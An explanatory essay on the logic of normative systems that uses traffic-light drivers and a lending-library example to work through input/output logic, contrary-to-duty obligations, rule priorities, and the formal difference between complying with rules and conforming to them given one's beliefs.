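# Respecting a normative system and merely complying with it: the formal conditions

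## What is a normative system, and what is it to comply with one?

A normative system is a body of rules, such as the highway code or the rules of chess, that fixes what certain agents must do, may do and must not do. Much of the work on such systems in logic, philosophy of law and computer science concerns how the rules relate to the agents who live under them. Suppose that three drivers have stopped at a red light. The dutiful driver stopped because she takes the rule about red lights to be binding on her. The watched driver would have driven on had she not seen a police car in the side street. The stalled driver's engine died a little way back, and he rolled to a halt at the line without noticing the light. None of them has broken the rule, and a camera over the junction would record much the same behaviour from each. Yet it is natural to think that only the dutiful driver respects the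 rule, and the question is what distinguishes her from the other two.

Legal philosophers have long discussed people like the watched driver. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes looked at law from the standpoint of a "bad man", who cares about it only because he wants to avoid its penalties. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that theories built around this figure leave out everybody who does what a rule requires because the rule requires it. Shapiro observes in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that the bad man conforms to the rules too, so accepting a rule must involve more than conforming to it. Any account of what else it involves has to start from a clear idea of what the rules are and what it takes merely to comply with them.

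### Rules that agents can break

In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre start from what they call a well-known definition, from the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones. It defines a normative system as a group of agents, human or artificial, whose interactions it is useful to see as governed by norms. The norms specify ideal behaviour and leave open the possibility that agents will sometimes depart from it.

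Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, object to the first half of this definition on the grounds that a normative system does not contain the agents themselves. For the present purpose they are surely right. The highway code existed before any of the three drivers passed a test, and each driver is subject to several systems at once, such as tax law and the rules of a tennis club. It is also better to keep an agent out of the system against which its decisions are measured. Here, then, a normative system, N for short, is a set of rules that apply to some agents in some situations. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whom Boella and colleagues also quote, define a system by its consequences: a body of sentences is normative if a "solution" follows from it for at least one case. The two definitions are easy to combine, since a legislator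 writes down the rules and the consequences follow when the rules are applied to a case, which is also when the question of compliance arises.

The second half of the definition, which Carmo and Jones stress, distinguishes a norm from a physical constraint. A red light and a concrete bollard both stop cars, but a driver can violate only the red light. The computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993 that people who wrote specifications for computer systems had mostly ignored this difference. Because their specifications ruled out illegal behaviour, they had no way to state what should happen when it occurred anyway. A library that chains its reference books to the desks makes it impossible for readers to take them home. A library that leaves the books loose and prohibits readers from removing them also needs a provision for readers who do so anyway. Boella and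 colleagues call norms soft constraints, as opposed to hard ones, and add that the system must therefore monitor behaviour and deal with violations.

The stalled driver's dead engine is a hard constraint, and it happens to have stopped his car where the rule requires. If every car had a device that cut the engine at red lights, all drivers would stop, and nobody could learn anything about their attitude to the rule by watching them.

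A norm must be one that agents can break, and Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of the logic of norms, thought it must also be one that they can keep. In his chapter on *Deontic Logic*, he takes a command to express a will to make somebody do something. Nobody can make a person both shut a window and leave it open on the same occasion, so a man who shouts at someone to do both, even with threats, has not commanded anything. Baker, however, allows in *The Varieties of Normativity* that a system may be inconsistent and may require and forbid the same act. These claims are less opposed than they sound if von Wright's argument is limited to single commands. Different people can write the laws in a statute book, and two of their commands can each be in order even though an agent subject to both cannot obey both, however much she wants to.

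Rules also differ from habits. In *Weightless Normativity*, Kaplan (2018) imagines that people generally add salt to their soup and eat it without slurping. Someone who leaves out the salt does something unusual, but someone who slurps does something impermissible, at least in societies with the relevant table manners. For Kaplan, a rule is distinguished by the fact that its existence makes some evaluative word, such as "impermissible", true of deviations from it. By itself, the fact that people stop at red lights establishes only a regularity.

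### Two kinds of rule

The rule at the traffic light, that stopping is obligatory if the light is red, is a regulative rule. Regulative rules have the form "if x, then y is obligatory" (or forbidden, or permitted), and they govern things people could do anyway, such as driving, which existed before traffic lights. The philosopher John Searle contrasted them with constitutive rules, which create the possibility of the thing they govern. His example was chess, which doesn't exist apart from its rules. Constitutive rules have the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, a red lamp counts as a stop signal on a pole at a road junction, but not in a shop window. Searle called plain facts, such as the fact that the lamp is red, brute facts. The fact that a stop signal is showing is an institutional fact, which holds only because a constitutive rule makes the lamp count as a stop signal.

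Boella and van der Torre show that a normative system could, in a sense, do without constitutive rules. They imagine a society in which a field that somebody has fenced counts as that person's property. Its legislators might adopt this constitutive rule together with a prohibition on trespassing on property, or they might simply prohibit people from entering fenced fields. The same acts are violations either way, but the two systems differ when the law changes. Suppose the legislators want to open up the fields beside the river. If they have the category of property, they can rule that a riverside field is not property, even if it is fenced, and leave the prohibition as it stands. If they instead permitted people to enter riverside property, the fields would remain property, and any other rules about property would still apply to them. Constitutive rules thus allow some economy in changing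 the law, though the system needs more rules to begin with.

Regulative rules oblige, prohibit or permit. Von Wright takes obligation and permission as basic and defines a prohibition as an obligation to refrain. Baker instead defines the forbidden as whatever the system does not permit, and the obligatory as the one option it does permit. The two accounts agree as long as the system permits or forbids everything, but real systems have gaps. Von Wright noticed that "You may not open the window" can mean that somebody has prohibited it, or merely that nobody has permitted it. A library with no rule about umbrellas, for example, has neither prohibited nor permitted them. These gaps do not affect compliance, because an agent commits a violation only by omitting what is obligatory or doing what the system prohibits, not by leaving a permission unused.

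Performing poorly is also different from violating a rule. Baker remarks that the rules of chess do not forbid losing, and that a bad move is not illegal just because it is bad. A beginner who gives away her queen, for example, has still complied fully with the rules.

### Stating what a system requires

Freemasonry, in John Broome's example, requires its members to roll up one trouser leg. Broome could state this without suggesting that anybody ought to do so. Laitinen, who quotes Broome in *Varieties of Normativity*, makes the general point that even a bad norm, one that nobody has any reason to follow, still divides behaviour into what is acceptable and what is unacceptable by that norm. Baker calls this formal normativity. Any standard that one can meet or fall short of has it, including club rules and ancient honour codes. He distinguishes it from the authoritative normativity that morality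 or reason may have. People who ignore a merely formal standard need not be making any mistake. In a story that Kaplan retells, Queen Victoria drank the water from her finger bowl at a banquet because her guest, the Shah of Persia, had just drunk his. She broke a rule of table manners, but few people would think she ought to have kept it.

A person can therefore truly say "N requires x" while rejecting N altogether. Von Wright explained this by an ambiguity in the word "ought". "You ought to open the window" can be used to give an order, or to report that such an order exists and is in force. When used as a report, it is true or false, and *Deontic Logic* calls what it expresses a norm-proposition. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* draws a similar distinction between two kinds of utterance, and holds that assertive utterances are made true by the norm system to which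 they refer.

Legal philosophers have argued at length about a case that seems to fall in between. In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) discusses an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his own law and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the answer is not what the friend thinks he really ought to do. Carpentier's example in *Legal Statements* is a meat-eater who warns a vegetarian off a dish that contains meat. Joseph Raz, who called such statements "detached", held that they are more than reports of fact because they are meant to guide the hearer. The speaker adopts the point of view of someone who accepts the norm, without sharing it. Whether this extra category is needed depends on what it means for a norm to be valid. If a valid norm is one that really binds, it is puzzling how an unbeliever can assert its validity,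 and Raz's category is meant to explain this. If a valid norm is simply one that belongs to the system, as Bulygin held, there is no puzzle, because anyone can say what belongs to a system. This weaker notion is enough to define compliance. On either view, an anarchist (Hans Kelsen's example) can say what the law requires as accurately as a judge can.

The watched driver may know the highway code by heart, so knowing the rules does not distinguish the dutiful driver from the watched one.

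### What an agent believes, and what it has to do

What N requires of an agent depends on the facts, but agents have to go by what they take the facts to be. The dutiful driver believes that there is a red lamp at the junction ahead, and the constitutive rule about lamps adds that a stop signal is showing. Her belief set relative to N consists of her beliefs about the plain facts and what N's constitutive rules add to them. The regulative rule is a conditional, and her belief set meets its condition, so she has an obligation to stop here and now. Logicians call this step from a conditional rule to a present obligation detachment. Her obligation set relative to N consists of the obligations that N's regulative rules detach from her belief set.

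Neither set depends on whether the agent cares about N. The watched driver sees the same lamp and has the same obligation to stop, and Kelsen's anarchist would too if he were driving. The stalled driver has not seen the lamp, so his obligation set contains nothing about stopping. Boella and van der Torre use the terms differently. They describe the normative system itself as an agent, which they acknowledge is a metaphor, with institutional facts as its beliefs and obligations as its goals. Here, a belief set relative to N starts from what a driver actually believes.

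An agent complies with N when its decisions fit the obligations that N detaches from the true facts, whatever its reasons. The stalled driver is the awkward case. He never decided to stop, but he made no decision that conflicts with the obligation, and his car is where the rule requires it to be. An agent conforms on its beliefs when its decisions fit its own obligation set instead. A driver who is dazzled by the low sun, mistakes a red light for a green one and drives on conforms on his beliefs but fails to comply.

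Readers from legal philosophy may be used to Raz's different use of these words. As Hass (2017) explains in *The Methods of Normativity*, a person complies in Raz's sense only if they act for the reason that the norm itself provides. Someone who does the required act for another reason merely conforms. Raz would therefore say that the dutiful driver complies and the watched driver conforms. In this report, both comply.

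"Respect" is ambiguous too. Respecting the speed limit often just means not exceeding it, and in that sense all three drivers respected the light. This report calls that compliance and uses "respect" for something stronger. An agent respects rules when it recognises them, accepts them as binding on it, conforms to them given its beliefs, and decides as it does because of them. This four-part definition is reconstructed from the literature on rules, and no standard text states it in this form. The stalled driver clearly does not meet it. The watched driver is harder to classify, since she knows the rule, sees that it applies to her and does what it requires.

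## How do a system's rules produce beliefs and obligations for an agent?

A driver at a red light has one obligation, to stop, and can identify it without formal logic. But most systems have many rules, some of which apply only to people who have already broken another. Working out what such a system requires of an agent at a given time takes a procedure that derives a set of obligations from the rules and the agent's beliefs. Logicians have proposed several such procedures, which sometimes give different obligations for the same agent.

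In a small lending library, for example, a stamped slip counts as a loan. A borrower must return a loan by day 14, counting from the day of the stamp, and a late borrower must pay 1 for each day after that. The library's normative system N is a pair (C, R), where C contains its constitutive rules, here only the loan rule, and R contains its regulative rules, the return rule and the charge rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) defines a normative system in nearly the same way, but adds a priority relation to settle conflicts between rules. The library doesn't need one until its rules conflict.

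It helps to have letters for four sentences. Let s mean that the librarian has stamped the borrower's slip, l that the book is on loan to her, r that she returns it by the end of day 14, and p that she pays the charge. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rules are:

C = {(s, l)}

R = {(l, r), (l ∧ ¬r, p)}

Each rule is an ordered pair, with its condition on the left and what follows from it on the right. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* also represents a norm as a pair, of a "ground" and a "consequence", but leaves gaps for individuals in both halves, so that a single return rule covers every borrower and every book. To apply the rule, one first fills the gaps with a particular borrower and book. The letters above stand for a case in which this has already been done.

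### From a stamp to a loan

It is day 3, and the borrower believes that the librarian stamped her slip. Call her beliefs about the plain facts F, so that F = {s}. (She also believes that the book is on her kitchen table, but that is not the belief that ¬r, because she still has eleven days to return it.) The condition of the loan rule is among her beliefs, so C adds l. In general, let out(C, F) stand for what the rules in C yield when one applies them to F, and Cn(X) for everything that follows logically from X. Her belief set relative to N is then

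B(F) = Cn(F ∪ out(C, F)).

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) suggest this construction in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* for handling legal terms such as "theft" and "ownership". A legal code defines such terms using other terms, and ultimately using natural facts. The code's obligations then apply to the facts together with whatever the definitions add.

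F appears twice in the formula because C does not return its own input. Boella and van der Torre had earlier used a logic in which everything counts as itself. They dropped it, arguing that counts-as rules sort plain facts into legal categories, and a plain fact is not one of those categories. For example, the rules classify a stamped slip as a loan, but its being a stamped slip is a plain fact. Boella and van der Torre add the context of a constitutive rule to its condition, so x counts as y in context c if y follows from x and c together under the rules. If a child stamps a slip while playing at libraries, the condition is not met and there is no loan.

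Constitutive rules can also form chains. If a loan to a child counts as a junior loan, and a junior loan counts as exempt from charges, we would naturally conclude that a loan to a child counts as exempt. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who gave one of the first logics of counts-as, accepted this kind of inference because they could not think of a counterexample. Others have criticised it, and Pigozzi and van der Torre report no consensus on the logic of counts-as. The dispute does not affect the library example, which has only one constitutive rule.

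A category like "loan" makes rules easier to change, as the fenced fields showed. It can also reduce their number, according to an argument the same survey takes from Lars Lindahl and Jan Odelstad. Suppose a library has five ways of starting a loan (a stamp, a machine, a telephone call and so on) and four consequences of having one. It needs twenty rules to connect each way directly to each consequence, but only nine if it uses the category. In real systems, people often want to change or suspend one of the connections, and rules often come from different authorities, so a single rule from "any of these five" to "all of those four" would often not be enough.

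The belief set relative to N may contain sentences the borrower would not recognise as her beliefs. Even if she mistook the stamp for a decoration, l belongs to the set because the library's rules put it there.

### From a loan to an obligation

The regulative rules take over where the constitutive ones stop. They apply to the belief set B(F) and not just to F, and this is why the return rule can mention loans without mentioning stamps. As a first attempt, her obligation set relative to N is

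O(F) = out(R, B(F)).

On day 3 her belief set contains s and l. The return rule's condition is met, so the rule detaches r, and she is obliged to return the book by day 14. The charge rule's condition also includes ¬r, which she does not believe, so that rule detaches nothing.

By day 16 she still hasn't returned the book. Now F = {s, ¬r}, because she has missed the deadline and nothing can change that. Her belief set contains s, l and ¬r, and the conditions of both regulative rules are met. The charge rule detaches p, which by now means a payment of 2. But the return rule detaches r again, so her obligations also include returning the book by a day that has already passed.

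It is unclear what sort of logic could govern such steps. An argument is normally valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but "Return the book by day 14" is neither true nor false, so it seems that it can't be a premise or a conclusion. This is Jørgensen's dilemma, named after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre responded to it with input/output logic, which they introduced in 2000. They treat a rule as a pair of sentences that has no truth value as a whole, although each sentence does. The rules take in facts and put out descriptions of what ought to be the case. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic to a secretarial assistant that prepares the inputs and unpacks the outputs. The report that N requires r, which is one of von Wright's norm-propositions, is true if and only if r is in the output.

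The word "obligatory" therefore does not appear in the pair (l, r). The right-hand side is an ordinary sentence about a book, and it describes an obligation only because of its place in a regulative rule. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* instead writes "shall" or "may" into the consequence. That makes it easier to distinguish kinds of permission, but the simpler notation is enough for the library's obligations.

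### Four output operations

So far "what the rules yield" has meant no more than matching conditions with beliefs. Makinson and van der Torre give four precise versions of it, out1 to out4, which differ in how much inference they allow. All four allow one to do the following with rules:

- strengthen the condition: from (a, x) infer (a ∧ b, x);
- combine outputs: from (a, x) and (a, y) infer (a, x ∧ y);
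- weaken the output: from (a, x) infer (a, y), if y follows logically from x.

The weakest operation, out1 (simple-minded output), allows nothing else. It takes everything that follows logically from the input, collects the right-hand sides of all the rules whose conditions are among these consequences, and adds whatever follows logically from that collection. In symbols, out1(R, A) = Cn(R(Cn(A))), where R(X) is the set of right-hand sides of the rules whose conditions are in X.

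Two more inferences distinguish the other operations. One is reasoning by cases, which goes from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a or b, x). Suppose the library uses red and black ink, with a constitutive rule for each, and a borrower's slip is so smudged that she knows only that the stamp was one or the other. Simple-minded output does not give her a loan, because neither rule's condition follows from what she believes. Basic output, out2, does give her one, because it applies the rules to every complete way the facts could be, given the input, and keeps the results common to all of them.

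Cumulative transitivity goes from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y). It allows one obligation to serve as the basis for another, which logicians call deontic detachment. Suppose the librarian cannot account for the coins that punctual borrowers leave on the desk, and so adds a rule that a borrower who returns a loan on time must not pay, written (l ∧ r, ¬p). On day 3 the borrower has to return the book. Under out3, the reusable version of simple-minded output, she already has an obligation not to pay, because out3 feeds the output r back into the rules as if it were a fact. The strongest operation, out4, allows both kinds of inference.

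| Operation | Inferences added | Smudged stamp: is there a loan? | No-payment rule, day 3: must she not pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | none | no | no |
| out2, basic | cases | yes | no |
| out3, simple-minded reusable | cumulative transitivity | no | yes |
| out4, basic reusable | both | yes | yes |

Both of the inferences that out4 adds have counterexamples. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) discusses one against reasoning by cases that goes back to Richard Jeffrey. Suppose a country ought to be disarmed if there will be a nuclear war, and ought to be disarmed if there will not be one. Reasoning by cases, it ought to be disarmed. But suppose also that the country ought to be armed if there will be peace if and only if it is armed. This third claim seems consistent with the first two. The inference looks safe for ink, whose colour nobody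 can now change, but much less safe when the agent's actions help determine which case occurs.

Pigozzi and van der Torre use two of Makinson's examples to explain his doubts about deontic detachment. In the first, instructions to authors require 12-point type if the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, and 10-point references if the main text is in 12-point type. An author whose text area is that size clearly has to use 10-point references. In the second, John owes Peter $1000, and if John pays, Peter must write him a receipt. John ought to pay, but it would be odd to conclude that Peter must write a receipt now, while John still has the money. Makinson attributed this to the passage of time and the change of person. An agent may assume her own future compliance when she works out her obligations, but not other people's. The no-payment rule concerns only the borrower, so the change of person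 is not a problem there, although some time still passes between returning a book and walking away from the desk.

For the library's original rules nothing hangs on the choice, because all four operations give the same output on both days.

### The late borrower

The obligation to pay on day 16 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it arises because the borrower has violated another obligation. Such obligations are a major source of trouble in the logic of norms, and the no-payment rule shows why. From the return rule and the no-payment rule, cumulative transitivity gives (l, ¬p). Strengthening the condition gives (l ∧ ¬r, ¬p). The charge rule is (l ∧ ¬r, p). Combining the outputs, a late borrower must both pay and not pay, and since everything follows from a contradiction, weakening the output makes everything obligatory. Simple-minded output avoids the contradiction, but it still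 includes the obligation to have returned the book by day 14.

The puzzle has the same form as one Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. It seems obvious that these four sentences are consistent, that none of them follows from the rest, and that he ought not to tell them.

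Standard deontic logic, in which "it ought to be that x" means that x is true in all ideal worlds, cannot easily respect all this. In the library example, with O for "it ought to be that", suppose the no-payment rule is O(if r then ¬p) and the charge rule is "if ¬r then Op". The late borrower then has contradictory obligations. One could write the charge rule as O(if ¬r then p) instead, but this already follows from Or, so the rule would add nothing to the obligation to return the book. The same is true of any other rule about late borrowers written this way, including one that rewarded them. Or one could write the no-payment rule as "if r then O¬p", but this follows from the fact that she did not return the book. Pigozzi and van der Torre go through these options and some more elaborate ones, using the example of a man who ought to avoid fast food but, if he eats it, ought to go to McDonald's.

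Makinson and van der Torre's own repair is to apply fewer rules. Take the facts as settled and find the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with those facts. More exactly, the maxfamily of R under input A is the collection of all subsets H of R such that out(H, A) is consistent with A and no further rule from R can join H without spoiling this. The constrained output, which one may write out∩(R, A), is whatever belongs to out(H, A) for every H in the maxfamily. An agent's obligation set relative to N is now

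O(F) = out∩(R, B(F)).

On day 3, nothing in the output conflicts with the borrower's beliefs, so the only member of the maxfamily is R and her obligation is r, as before. On day 16, any set that contains the return rule yields r, which contradicts ¬r, so that rule is excluded. The charge rule and the no-payment rule can both stay, but the condition of the no-payment rule is not met. Her only remaining obligation is therefore p, to pay 2.

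| | Plain beliefs F | C adds | Unconstrained output of R | Obligation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | s | l | r | r |
| Day 16 | s, ¬r | l | r, p | p |

(The table leaves out each entry's further logical consequences.) The results for Chisholm's man are also correct. Pigozzi and van der Torre check that his three norms are coherent and that none is redundant, meaning that removing any one of them would change the output for some set of facts.

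Whole rules are removed, rather than just the obligations that nobody can meet any more, because other obligations may have been derived from those. If the borrower ought to return the book on time, then by weakening she ought to return it on time or burn it. If we remove only the impossible obligation on day 16, the second one remains, and she can now satisfy it only by burning the book. James Forrester's puzzle about the gentle murderer works in a similar way. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Not killing entails not killing gently, so Smith also has an obligation not to kill gently, and even when he is going to kill Jones, he could still satisfy it by killing him brutally. Removing the rule against killing, given that Smith will break it, also removes everything derived from it and leaves only the obligation to be gentle.

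The repair creates another problem, because on day 16 it removes the obligation to return the book on time from the borrower's obligation set, and with it the evidence that she violated anything. Parent and van der Torre think that any adequate logic of norms must still be able to derive an obligation after its violation, since an obligation that nobody can violate is hardly an obligation. It seems best to keep both outputs. The constrained output contains the obligations the agent has to act on. The unconstrained output, computed with out1 so that it does not explode, is used to identify violations. The borrower has violated an obligation if it is in that output and its negation is among the facts.

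Nothing in the set requires her to return the book now, either. She can no longer return it by day 14, but she could still return it today. Logicians have noticed the same thing about a holiday cottage whose regulations prohibit fences and require any fence to be white. An owner who has put up a fence could still take it down, unlike a murderer, who cannot undo the killing. Yet once the fence is among the settled facts, the owner's only obligation under constrained output is to paint it white. A library that wants late books back needs a separate rule requiring their return, or it must rely on the daily charge to get people to return them.

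A third difficulty arises only with the reusable operations. In an example of Makinson's that Parent and van der Torre discuss, a host who invites Alice to dinner ought to invite Bob, one who invites Bob ought to invite Carol, and one who invites Carol ought not to invite Alice. Suppose the host has invited Alice. Applying all three rules with out3 yields that she should not be invited, which conflicts with the facts, so any one of the rules must be dropped. Depending on which one is dropped, the host ought to invite Bob and Carol, only Bob, or nobody else. No obligation appears in all three results, so the constrained output is empty. Makinson at first wanted the answer to be Bob and Carol, but later, with van der Torre, accepted that there are three answers. With out1 there is no conflict, and the host ought to invite Bob.

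An older approach does not need maxfamilies. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking possible situations from better to worse and asking what holds in the best of those still open, so that an agent can, in his phrase, "make the best out of the sad circumstances". For the library, returning the book on time without paying is best, being late and paying comes next, and being late without paying is worse. Given that the borrower is late, she ought to pay. This approach gives the right conditional obligations, but the ranking does not contain any rules. Two libraries with different rules might have the same ranking, so we cannot use it to ask which of a library's rules an agent's decision depends on. An account of respect has to allow that question, so input/output logic is the better tool for this purpose, despite its drawbacks.

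### Conflicts and priorities

Rules can also clash when nobody has broken any. Suppose the town imposes a quarantine, and the library adds the rule (q, ¬r), which says that a borrower in quarantine until after day 14 must not return a book by that day. On day 3 a quarantined borrower believes s and q, and her belief set also contains l. The return rule requires r and the quarantine rule requires ¬r. The maxfamily therefore has two members, one without the return rule and one without the quarantine rule. The first yields ¬r and the second yields r, so the constrained output contains neither, and she has no obligation either way.

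Pigozzi and van der Torre describe both this sceptical answer and a bolder one, which counts as obligatory anything that at least one member of the maxfamily yields. On the bolder answer, the borrower has an obligation to return the book and an obligation not to, but no obligation to do both, which would be impossible. They suggest reading the bold output as the obligations that hold at first sight, and the sceptical output as those that remain when one has considered everything.

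The library surely meant the quarantine rule to win, and it can make this explicit by ranking that rule above the return rule. Formally, a priority relation orders sets of rules, and the output is what the best sets in the maxfamily all produce. Boella and van der Torre give an example with the same structure, in which one rule always requires m, a second requires ¬m if o holds, and a third is irrelevant. They rank the set containing the second and third rules above its rivals, so given o the output is ¬m. Likewise, the quarantined borrower must keep the book at home.

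So she keeps the book, and on day 16 the library charges her 2. The charge rule applies when there is a loan and the book was not back by day 14, so it applies to her even though she did what the system required. The priority settled which of two rules she should follow, but it did not separate violations, which the charge rule was meant to target, from exceptions. The library could amend the charge rule, or it could change what counts as what, as the legislators did with the riverside fields. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a court case in which a blind person wanted to keep a guide dog on premises where a statute banned dogs. A judge may not rewrite a statute, but may conclude that a guide dog does not count as a "dog" in the statute's sense, and then there is no conflict to resolve. If the library's rules used the term "overdue", and a constitutive rule defined it, the library could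 likewise rule that a loan in quarantine is not overdue.

Neufeld instead uses defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions are built into the rules. For example, drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and a constitutive rule makes turning right count as proceeding. The prohibition is a defeasible rule, which holds unless something defeats it. The permission is a "defeater", which can block the prohibition but cannot establish an obligation. A ranking of the rules settles the remaining conflicts. Because the conditions and conclusions are simple statements and their negations, a computer can find all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Neufeld uses this to check the moves of a program that is learning to play a version of Pac-Man. The tradeoff is a more restricted language than that of input/output logic.

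Priorities among individual rules do not always determine how to rank sets of rules. In John Horty's example, as Parent and van der Torre retell it, a priest says to turn the heating on. A bishop, who outranks him, says to open the window. A cardinal, who outranks both, says not to open the window if the heating is on. The clerics' ranking alone does not determine which of three readings to adopt. On the first, one obeys the strongest command that applies at each step, so one opens the window and then turns the heating on, which disobeys the cardinal. On the second, one turns the heating on and leaves the window shut, so the priest's command in effect defeats the bishop's. On the third, one opens the window and leaves the heating off, which disobeys only the priest. The third seems to me the most sensible way to obey the three clerics, but each reading is useful in other cases.

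Sometimes neither of two conflicting obligations outranks the other. Sartre's student had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance, and may have had no common scale for the two. A rescuer who can save only one of two identical twins has a common scale, but the two obligations weigh the same on it. The sceptical output still contains an obligation in such cases. One member of the maxfamily requires the rescuer to save the first twin and the other requires saving the second, so by weakening, each requires saving one twin or the other. Because both members require this, it is what the rescuer ought to do.

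### Unnoticed consequences and missing beliefs

The twins example supports weakening, but weakening also produces some absurd obligations. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that, in standard deontic logic, if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. The borrower's obligation on day 3 to return the book or burn it is just as absurd. Defenders of weakening usually reply that such obligations sound odd because the English word "or" suggests a free choice. The borrower is still obliged to return the book, so burning it would satisfy the weaker obligation but violate the stronger one, and her obligations taken together don't permit it.

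Weakening causes a more serious problem when rules conflict. Suppose an agent has an obligation to do a and an obligation not to. Weakening the first gives her an obligation to do a or b, for any b. Combining this with the second gives her an obligation to do b without a, and so to do b. No step involves a contradictory obligation, so banning contradictory obligations does not help. Parent and van der Torre conclude that if one detaches an obligation from every rule whose condition is met, one cannot both combine and weaken obligations freely, and they give up weakening. Constrained output keeps weakening and gives up detaching from every rule. For an account of compliance, constrained output seems preferable because it gives the rescuer a sensible obligation, but its obligation set depends on a fairly heavy calculation that few agents could carry out.

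The same is true of belief sets. Because B(F) contains everything that follows from the borrower's beliefs and the library's constitutive rules, it contains theorems she has never heard of and consequences she would need a long time to work out. If she borrows a dozen books with different stamps and several renewals, she may have an obligation that follows from her beliefs only by a long argument. If she overlooks it, her decisions fail to fit her obligation set, even though she may have done everything she thought the rules required. One could replace Cn with a weaker notion of what an agent can reasonably be expected to infer, but one would then have to specify how much that is, and the answer is unlikely to be the same for a child with a picture book and a solicitor with a lease.

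Missing beliefs cause the opposite problem by leaving out obligations that should be in the set. In the mild case of the smudged stamp, the borrower knew that she had a loan on either hypothesis, so reasoning by cases recovered the obligation that simple-minded output had lost. But no operation can recover the obligation for a borrower who never saw the librarian stamp her slip. Her set lacks the obligation that the true facts detach, as does the set of the stalled driver who missed the light.

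A borrower who cannot remember on day 16 whether she returned her book believes s but neither r nor ¬r. The charge rule does not apply to her beliefs, so she has no obligation to pay. Since r is consistent with everything she believes, she still has an obligation to return the book by day 14, even though that day has passed. Makinson admitted that his representation of norms leaves out time. Presumably she ought to check whether she still has the book, but the library has no rule about that.

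## When do all of an agent's decisions conform to the rules?

Five people live near the library. Ana borrows a book and returns it on day 12 because the return rule requires her to. Ben also returns his on day 12, but only because he visits every other Saturday and brings back whatever books he has at home. He has never heard of the rule. Cem returns his on day 12 only to avoid the charge. Dora misreads the date on her stamp as two days later than it is. She returns her book on day 16, believing that it is day 14, and pays 2 when the librarian shows her the mistake. Eli never borrows anything.

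Ana, Ben and Cem clearly did what the library requires. Dora's and Eli's cases are less clear, and even the easy verdicts depend on which decisions we consider. Cem did nothing wrong on day 12, but he might have kept the book if he had known that the librarian was too shy to ask for money.

### Decisions and obligations

A decision function d assigns an action d(w) to every situation w in which the agent has to choose. Let T(w) be the plain facts that are settled in w, and F(w) the plain facts as the agent takes them to be. Applying the library's rules to F(w) gives the agent's obligation set, O(F(w)), as before, and applying them to T(w) gives O(T(w)), the obligations she has whether or not she knows the facts behind them.

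An action a fits the obligations that N detaches from some plain facts X if the agent's doing a is consistent with X, whatever C adds to X, and the fulfilment of every obligation in O(X), all taken together. In symbols, B(X) ∪ {a} ∪ O(X) is consistent, where a stands for the sentence that the agent does a. Keeping the book at home on day 3 fits the obligation to return it by day 14, because there is still time to return it, but keeping it at home until midnight on day 14 does not.

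Compliance and conformity on beliefs now differ only in the facts they start from:

- d complies with N in w if d(w) fits the obligations that N detaches from T(w);
- d conforms on beliefs to N in w if d(w) fits the obligations that N detaches from F(w).

These definitions also locate Dora's violation. By day 16, the constrained output no longer includes the obligation to return the book on time, but it still did on day 14, when she kept the book at home until midnight. Checking her decisions one at a time therefore finds a violation that can't be seen from her obligations on day 16.

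### When the two coincide

T(w) and F(w) agree on everything the rules mention if exactly the same sentences in the rules' vocabulary follow from each. The vocabulary has to include the terms that describe the agent's options and, because the return rule has a deadline, the date. Ignorance counts as disagreement, just as error does. The stalled driver, for example, had no false belief about the traffic light but lacked a true one.

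If T(w) and F(w) agree in this sense, then d complies in w if and only if it conforms on beliefs in w. The proof below is for simple-minded output and consistent beliefs.

1. A constitutive rule applies when its condition follows from the plain facts. The condition is in the rules' vocabulary, so it follows from T(w) if and only if it follows from F(w). C therefore adds the same institutional facts to both. Call their conjunction i.
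2. A sentence x in the rules' vocabulary follows from T(w) and i together just in case "if i then x" follows from T(w) alone. This conditional is in the rules' vocabulary too, so it follows from T(w) if and only if it follows from F(w). Hence B(T(w)) and B(F(w)) agree on everything the rules mention.
3. The same regulative rules therefore have their conditions met, and the same sets of rules have an output consistent with the facts. So O(T(w)) = O(F(w)).
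4. An action fails to fit these obligations if the belief set entails that she cannot both do it and fulfil them all. That is again a claim in the rules' vocabulary, so B(T(w)) entails it if and only if B(F(w)) does. The action d(w) fits in both cases or in neither.

Agreement between an agent's beliefs and the facts the rules mention is sufficient but not necessary. If Ana thought day 12 was day 11, she would be wrong about something the rules mention, but returning the book would conform to the rules on either day.

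Without agreement between beliefs and facts, an agent can meet one standard but not the other. On day 14, Dora conforms on her beliefs because she thinks it is only day 12, but she does not comply. The opposite case is a borrower whose calendar runs two days fast. On day 12 she believes it is day 14, but she keeps the book overnight to finish it and returns it on day 13. She complies, although as far as she knew, her decision to keep the book broke the rule.

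Computer scientists who design rule-following programs often assume that the agent's beliefs match the facts. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the agent's internal state accurately represents its environment, so that "it holds" and "the agent believes that it holds" are equivalent. Under that assumption, a proof that the agent conforms to the rules relative to its beliefs is also a proof that it complies with them.

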